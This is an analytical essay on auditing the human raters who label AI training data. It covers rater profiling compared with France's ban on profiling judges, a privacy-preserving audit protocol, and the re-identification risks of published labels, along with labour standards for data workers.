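The best argument against the French ban is that judges can send people to prison or back to a country they fled, so the public has a strong claim to know how they use that power. A rater has no power over any particular person, even though thousands of labels together can affect a model that millions of people use. The developer decides how to use those labels and should answer for the result, and publishing a rater's name and error rate would do little to make that happen.

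France's constitution protects judges from being told how to decide a case, and parties who think a judge was wrong can usually appeal. Raters work under instructions, and nobody reviews most of their labels. A developer therefore has a better reason than a government to check and correct individual decisions. The difference is smaller when the developer wants the rater's own opinion, for example on whether a joke is offensive.

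The French ban targets people who reuse published judgments, while a rater audit is usually internal. France's own practice suggests that the difference matters, since the state evaluates judges itself but bans outsiders from profiling them. But an internal audit can become more like an outside profile if a vendor shares raters' scores with all its clients. A rater who scored badly because one laboratory's instructions were confusing could then lose work with the vendor's other clients, who don't know how that laboratory calculated the score.

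If litigants can choose their judge, some gain at the expense of others. Suppose one judge grants 70% of claims and another grants 30%, and each can hear 100 similar cases. Under random assignment, every claimant has a 50% chance of winning. If 100 well-informed claimants take all of the lenient judge's places, their chance rises to 70% and the other 100 claimants' chance falls to 30%. Neither judge has become less fair, and 100 of the 200 claims still succeed.

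Laboratories, in contrast, are supposed to choose their raters. Picking a doctor to judge medical answers doesn't wrong anyone. But choosing raters becomes much more like choosing a judge when a laboratory is evaluating its own product. Suppose half of a pool of raters prefer its model to a competitor's 60% of the time, and the other half prefer it 40% of the time. Across the whole pool, the two models would tie. A laboratory that used rater profiles to select only the first half could announce a 60% win rate without improving the model or altering any labels. For such comparisons, laboratories should choose raters at random from a pool defined in advance.

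### Pressure towards the average, and published rankings

The French concern about pressure on judges does apply to raters. A judge who grants 20 asylum claims out of 100, while colleagues average 45, could reach the average by granting any 25 of the claims they now reject, including the weakest. The judge would look more normal without becoming more accurate. Raters scored on agreement face the same temptation, and they lack the strong job protection that French judges have.

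Rankings make this pressure worse and are often misleading. Suppose 20 raters, who all get 80% of items right in the long run, each judge 50 items. By chance alone, the top rater will typically score about 90% and the bottom one about 70%. If the platform publishes a leaderboard, colleagues and clients will see a large difference in skill that doesn't exist. The bottom rater will have a reason to copy the others, and the top rater to avoid difficult items.

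The French ban is meant to protect the courts from litigants and political campaigns. Raters seldom face either, so the case for a criminal ban doesn't apply to them. Such a ban would also be a poor fit for rater audits because it would forbid analysis as well as exposure, so a developer couldn't find out that one account was clicking at random. The Social Security Administration's tool is a better model for most rater audits. Under that model, raters could see their own results and the reasons behind them, and clients would see only figures for the whole group.

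## Designing an audit that reveals little about each rater

A developer needs to know whether the labels are good enough to train on and, if they aren't, whether the cause is the instructions, the working conditions or a few individuals. It can check these in that order and open individual records only at the last step, since it rarely needs to know which named person gave which answer. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence below, though several of its parts are in use.

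| Step | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down what the audit is for | Someone later uses quality scores to cut pay | A purpose as vague as "improving quality" permits almost anything |
| 2. Check instructions and shifts before people | Raters take the blame for a bad question or a long shift | One dishonest rater disappears into the average |
| 3. Replace names with codes, and keep the key away from the laboratory | Laboratory staff look up a named rater's record | Written comments can still give the rater away |
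| 4. Separate the people who estimate reliability from those who decide on pay | A statistical weight turns into a pay cut | The two teams can still talk to each other |
| 5. Set cutoffs and deletion dates in advance | A manager moves the cutoff to catch a particular person | Everyone follows a badly chosen cutoff |
| 6. Show raters their own results | Errors in the record go unnoticed | Raters change their answers to suit the score |
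| 7. Let raters contest the results | A wrong finding stands | Raters who fear retaliation keep quiet |

### Instructions and shifts first

Some of the inconsistency in raters' answers comes from how the question is asked. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which the pattern of answers changed dramatically once people could reply "I don't know". Before scoring any rater, a developer could therefore let raters declare ties and see how many of the reversals disappear.

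Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference datasets often include timestamps but seldom record breaks, workload or what raters had seen earlier. A developer can log these working conditions by shift, without naming any rater.

Suppose 200 raters work in four shifts of 50. Each makes 400 judgments a week, and 5% of these are repeated items, which gives 20 repeats per rater and 1,000 per shift. If raters give the same answer 90% of the time, the 95% margin of error for n repeats is roughly 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n):

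| Whose consistency | Repeats | Time needed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 20 | One week | 13 points |
| One rater | 96 | About five weeks | 6 points |
| One shift of 50 raters | 1,000 | One week | 1.9 points |

The last figure is slightly optimistic, because 20 repeats from one rater give the developer less information than 20 from different raters would. A careless rater, for example, is likely to fail many of the 20. If raters' true consistency varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the shift's margin grows to about 2.3 points. The developer would still have about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two shifts within a week.

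A difference in one week doesn't show that night shifts are worse in general. All 50 raters may have had the same bad week, perhaps because of a batch of distressing prompts, so the developer should look at several weeks before changing the rota.

### What averages can and can't answer

Pooled results can show whether new instructions made raters more consistent, whether errors rise late in a shift, whether raters favour the output on the left, and whether the group's standards are drifting. They are almost useless for detecting fraud. If one rater in a shift of 50 clicks at random, the shift's consistency falls from 90% to 89.2%, which is well within the margin of error. A saboteur who reliably picks the worse output doesn't lower consistency at all.

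*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, shows why some individual records are necessary. The researchers noticed that several prolific workers on Mechanical Turk were labelling posts without reading them, although they had passed the platform's usual checks. The researchers compared each worker's labels with the majority label from the seven other people who judged the same posts. They removed the labels of anyone who agreed less than 25% of the time and had others redo the work. They opened later batches only to workers with at least 20 labels and 50% agreement.

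No average would have identified these workers, but the cutoffs could also miss workers who weren't judging the posts. Most posts took neither side on Brexit, so a worker who always answered "neither" would have passed. The 25% cutoff would also often have missed someone choosing at random among the three answers, who would match the majority about a third of the time.

Developers also need individual records to find shared accounts, to weight labels by reliability and to train a rater who has misunderstood one rule. Only the rater has to see the record for training, because software can show them the items they got wrong and the rule that applies.

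An audit can look for fraud without ranking every rater. In the example, a random clicker has an 87% chance of giving the same answer on 12 or fewer of the week's 20 repeats, while a rater with 90% consistency has a 0.04% chance. If the developer flagged everyone who scored 12 or lower, it would wrongly flag one of 200 such consistent raters about once every 12 weeks. Software could run this check and report only the codes of raters who fail, who would then get a second test.

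The same cutoff would flag too many careful raters on harder items. If they repeat their choice only 68% of the time, as people did in the study of chatbot answers described earlier, it would flag about 29% of them every week. A developer should therefore base the cutoff on a pilot and use pairs with a clear winner.

Averages can also reveal individual results. Suppose a manager learns that the raters on a shift matched on 900 of 1,000 repeats, then asks for the same figure with one rater left out and gets 884 of 980. Subtraction shows that this rater matched on 16 of 20. Fixing the groups in advance and refusing custom requests prevents most of this.

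A stronger protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise in proportion to the most that one person could change the result. One rater can move the shift's average by at most 2 points. At a fairly strict setting (a privacy parameter of 1), the noise would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, more than twice the sampling error. For the average of all 200 raters, it would be only 0.7 points. The developer could therefore use this protection for the whole workforce, but the noise would be too large for weekly comparisons between shifts. Each further figure the developer releases also weakens the guarantee.

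### Who holds the key

Under this protocol, the vendor gives each rater a random code for each project and keeps the list that links codes to names. The laboratory chooses the test items and receives labels under the codes. The laboratory can then score each rater without knowing who they are, and the vendor doesn't know which items are tests.

If the rater behind a code fails two tests, the laboratory sends the evidence to a reviewer at the vendor, who looks up only that rater's name. Managers who decide on pay see the reviewer's finding but not the running score. Because the laboratory runs the tests, the vendor also doesn't have to check the labels it sells. The arrangement fails if the laboratory can demand the names, so the contract has to forbid that.

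OpenAI's anonymised selection of InstructGPT's raters was a modest version of this.

A code protects a rater's identity only if it isn't used elsewhere. Mechanical Turk identified workers by a 14-character code that Amazon also used across its other services, according to UT Austin News' *Amazon’s Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013). Researchers widely believed the code was unique to Mechanical Turk, but a web search for it often turned up the worker's product reviews and wish lists, and sometimes a name and photograph. Amazon told the researchers it was unlikely to break the link between its services. CloudResearch's *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs* describes a fix in which an intermediary gives researchers an encrypted code instead of the original.

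Written comments are harder to disguise. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who had labelled pairs of sentences and explained each label. The researchers trained software to tell which of the four had written an explanation, after removing some of the influence of the sentences themselves. It was right 57.3% of the time from one label and explanation, and 96.4% of the time from groups of 50, compared with 25% for random guessing.

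Picking one rater out of 200 would be harder, and the software needed earlier samples of each person's work. But a laboratory that keeps old comments has such samples and could use them to link a rater's new code to an old one. It could instead ask raters to tick reasons from a list, but it would then lose some of the best evidence for telling a thoughtful dissenter from a careless rater. A sensible compromise is to collect written reasons only for a small sample and delete them after review.

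### Deletion dates and appeals

In the example, a laboratory might keep each rater's repeat results for seven weeks, allowing five weeks to reach a usable estimate and two for an appeal. After that, it would keep only weekly totals for each shift. It could still detect a drift in the group's standards over six months, but not in an individual rater's. Deleting a score also doesn't change a model already trained on labels weighted by that score.

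Raters should see their results with the margin of error, because someone who scores 16 out of 20 may be more accurate than the score suggests. On contested items, they shouldn't see how colleagues answered, since they could copy those answers. The legal duties of notice and human review described earlier set a minimum for some platforms, and an appeal process can go further by covering low scores that haven't yet led to a suspension.

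Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, assessed Appen, a large data-labelling company, at its site in Cavite in the Philippines. Workers there can contest quality audits that affect their performance scores. During the assessment, Appen stopped using Time Doctor, a monitoring tool that can record screens, and removed a clause about collecting data on union membership from its privacy notice.

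Fairwork still gave Appen only 4 points out of 10. Some projects measured "tool time", which stopped counting after two minutes of inactivity. One worker said that she and her colleagues asked each other to "hit our mouse just to go to the toilet". Another said people had lost their jobs after complaining. The evidence comes from 129 survey responses and 14 interviews at a site with about 1,400 data workers, so it can't show how common these experiences were. But it does show that removing one monitoring tool doesn't end pressure from another, and that workers may not use an appeal process if they think complaining is dangerous. Letting raters appeal under their codes would help a little, but only until someone had to look up their names.

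### What published labels reveal

Laboratories and researchers sometimes publish preference data. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) distinguishes four levels of detail: one final label per item, the split of votes, each rater's labels under a code instead of a name, and those labels plus facts about the rater such as race or age.

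"On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets" recommends publishing each rater's labels, preferably anonymously, and personal details where the publisher can do so responsibly, because majority votes can hide disagreement among raters. In a dataset of emotions, the majority's labels for disgust had very low agreement with 27 of the 82 raters. In another dataset, on whether texts were positive or negative, White raters agreed with the majority more than Black raters did (a kappa of 0.42 compared with 0.37), a difference that could not have been found without data on race.

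That second dataset also shows how published labels can expose a rater. Prabhakaran and colleagues mention that it had four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander raters, two Middle Eastern raters and one non-binary rater. Anyone who knew that the non-binary rater had taken part could find all of that person's labels without a name. The researchers left groups of fewer than 50 raters out of their analysis because those groups had too little data. A publisher could merge such groups before release, but that would hide the minority views that publishing was meant to reveal.

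*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicts ratings without linking answers to individual raters. It finds that survey questions about people's online preferences are extremely useful for this and less invasive than extensive demographic questions. A long enough list of survey answers could still identify someone.

Removing personal details doesn't make labels anonymous. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) demonstrated the problem in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, using film ratings that Netflix had published under codes for about 480,000 subscribers. Eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, were enough to single out 99% of records if the dates were accurate to within 14 days. Two ratings were enough for 68% if the dates were accurate to within three days. The researchers also matched some records to public reviews and uncovered people's apparent political preferences.

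Film ratings are unusually revealing because each person watches a tiny, distinctive share of the available films. Preference labels can be even easier to trace. When only one rater judges each pair, as with most InstructGPT comparisons, knowing one pair a person judged is enough to find their code and every other label attached to it. A colleague might have seen the pair on the rater's screen, or the rater might have complained in a forum about a strange prompt.

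If all 200 raters judge the same pairs, identifying one of them takes more known answers. Suppose any two raters agree 73% of the time, independently on each pair. If 27 of one rater's answers are known, any other given rater has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching them all, so those 27 would usually identify the rater. Telling apart raters with similar views would take more answers.

Adding noise to the labels is a poor solution. If the publisher reverses 10% of them at random, a 90–10 split becomes about 82–18. Researchers who know the rate can correct for this, but they need about 2.6 times as many labels for the same precision. Someone who knew 100 of a rater's true answers would still find that about 90 matched the labels under that rater's code, compared with about 68 under a typical other code. Narayanan and Shmatikov likewise concluded that noise heavy enough to protect people in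 a set of film ratings would ruin the data.

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that publishing individual medical labels is normally low-risk if the raters' codes are random and only loosely linked to institutions and dates, because identifying anyone would take "substantial prior knowledge and effort". This is reasonable for a click on an X-ray, which reveals little about the rater, but less convincing for a judgment about abortion or for any dataset that includes written comments.

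Identifying people also takes less effort than it used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 338 Hacker News forum users whose real identities were known, after removing direct identifiers from their profiles. The models correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to identify than most people.

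The researchers also tried to identify people from transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published partly redacted for privacy. They judged that they had identified nine. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports an earlier attack on the same transcripts that identified six. Scientists describing their research reveal far more about themselves than raters explaining why one answer is clearer. But a lawyer or doctor who draws on their own cases when rating may reveal nearly as much, so a publisher should leave out written reasons by default.

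### Existing standards, and what laboratories promise

Three sets of standards cover parts of this protocol. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, has written guidelines for companies that buy data work. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) provides questions for researchers to answer when they publish a dataset. Fairwork's principles apply to the companies that employ the workers.

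| Standard | Main subjects | Protection for raters | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Pay, pilots, instructions, communication | A way to contest rejected work | The company itself |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Task, choice of raters, platform, disagreement, release | Asks whether raters can withdraw their data | Readers of the answers |
| Fairwork | Pay, conditions, contracts, management, representation | Appeals, data minimisation, no excessive surveillance | Fairwork, using documents and interviews |

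Partnership on AI gives the most practical help with the early steps. Its *Data Enrichment Checklist* (2022) tells companies to state in the instructions how they will accept or reject work and what the data is for. Its *Transparency Template* (2024) asks teams whether they ran a pilot and whether pay covers the time workers spend reading instructions. Paying for that time protects the labels as well as the raters, who would otherwise have a reason to skim.

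CrowdWorkSheets is better on disagreement among raters and on publishing data. It warns developers against accidentally making raters identifiable, and asks how individual answers relate to the final labels. But a developer could answer all 25 of its questions without revealing how long it keeps scores on individual raters or whether the raters can see them.

Google DeepMind has made one of the more specific public commitments. Partnership on AI's *AI is powered by data enrichment workers* reports that DeepMind adopted the partnership's guidelines throughout the organisation. According to Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*, staff from five teams, including legal and security, review each proposed project. Researchers can request exceptions to some rules, but they must always pay a living wage and give workers a way to contact them about problems.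 Partnership on AI developed the guidelines with DeepMind, so this account is not independent, and it doesn't cover how often workers have used the rules successfully.

A laboratory that hires raters through outside platforms, as Anthropic does, has to put most of the safeguards in the vendor's contract. Fairwork has started a certification scheme that encourages companies to do this, with follow-up audits after one or two years. According to *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond* (Gaudio and Nogarede, 2025), no European data protection authority has approved a certificate for handling workers' data.

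Gaudio and Nogarede also argue that individual rights are too weak when employers hold so much more power than workers, and that workers need collective oversight. A rater who sees only their own low score can't tell whether the cutoff is unfair to everyone. Elected representatives could check the audit's purpose, cutoffs and deletion dates, and how many raters it flagged and later cleared, without seeing anyone's score. Appen already has a workers' forum with elected leaders, which meets monthly during paid time and could do this.
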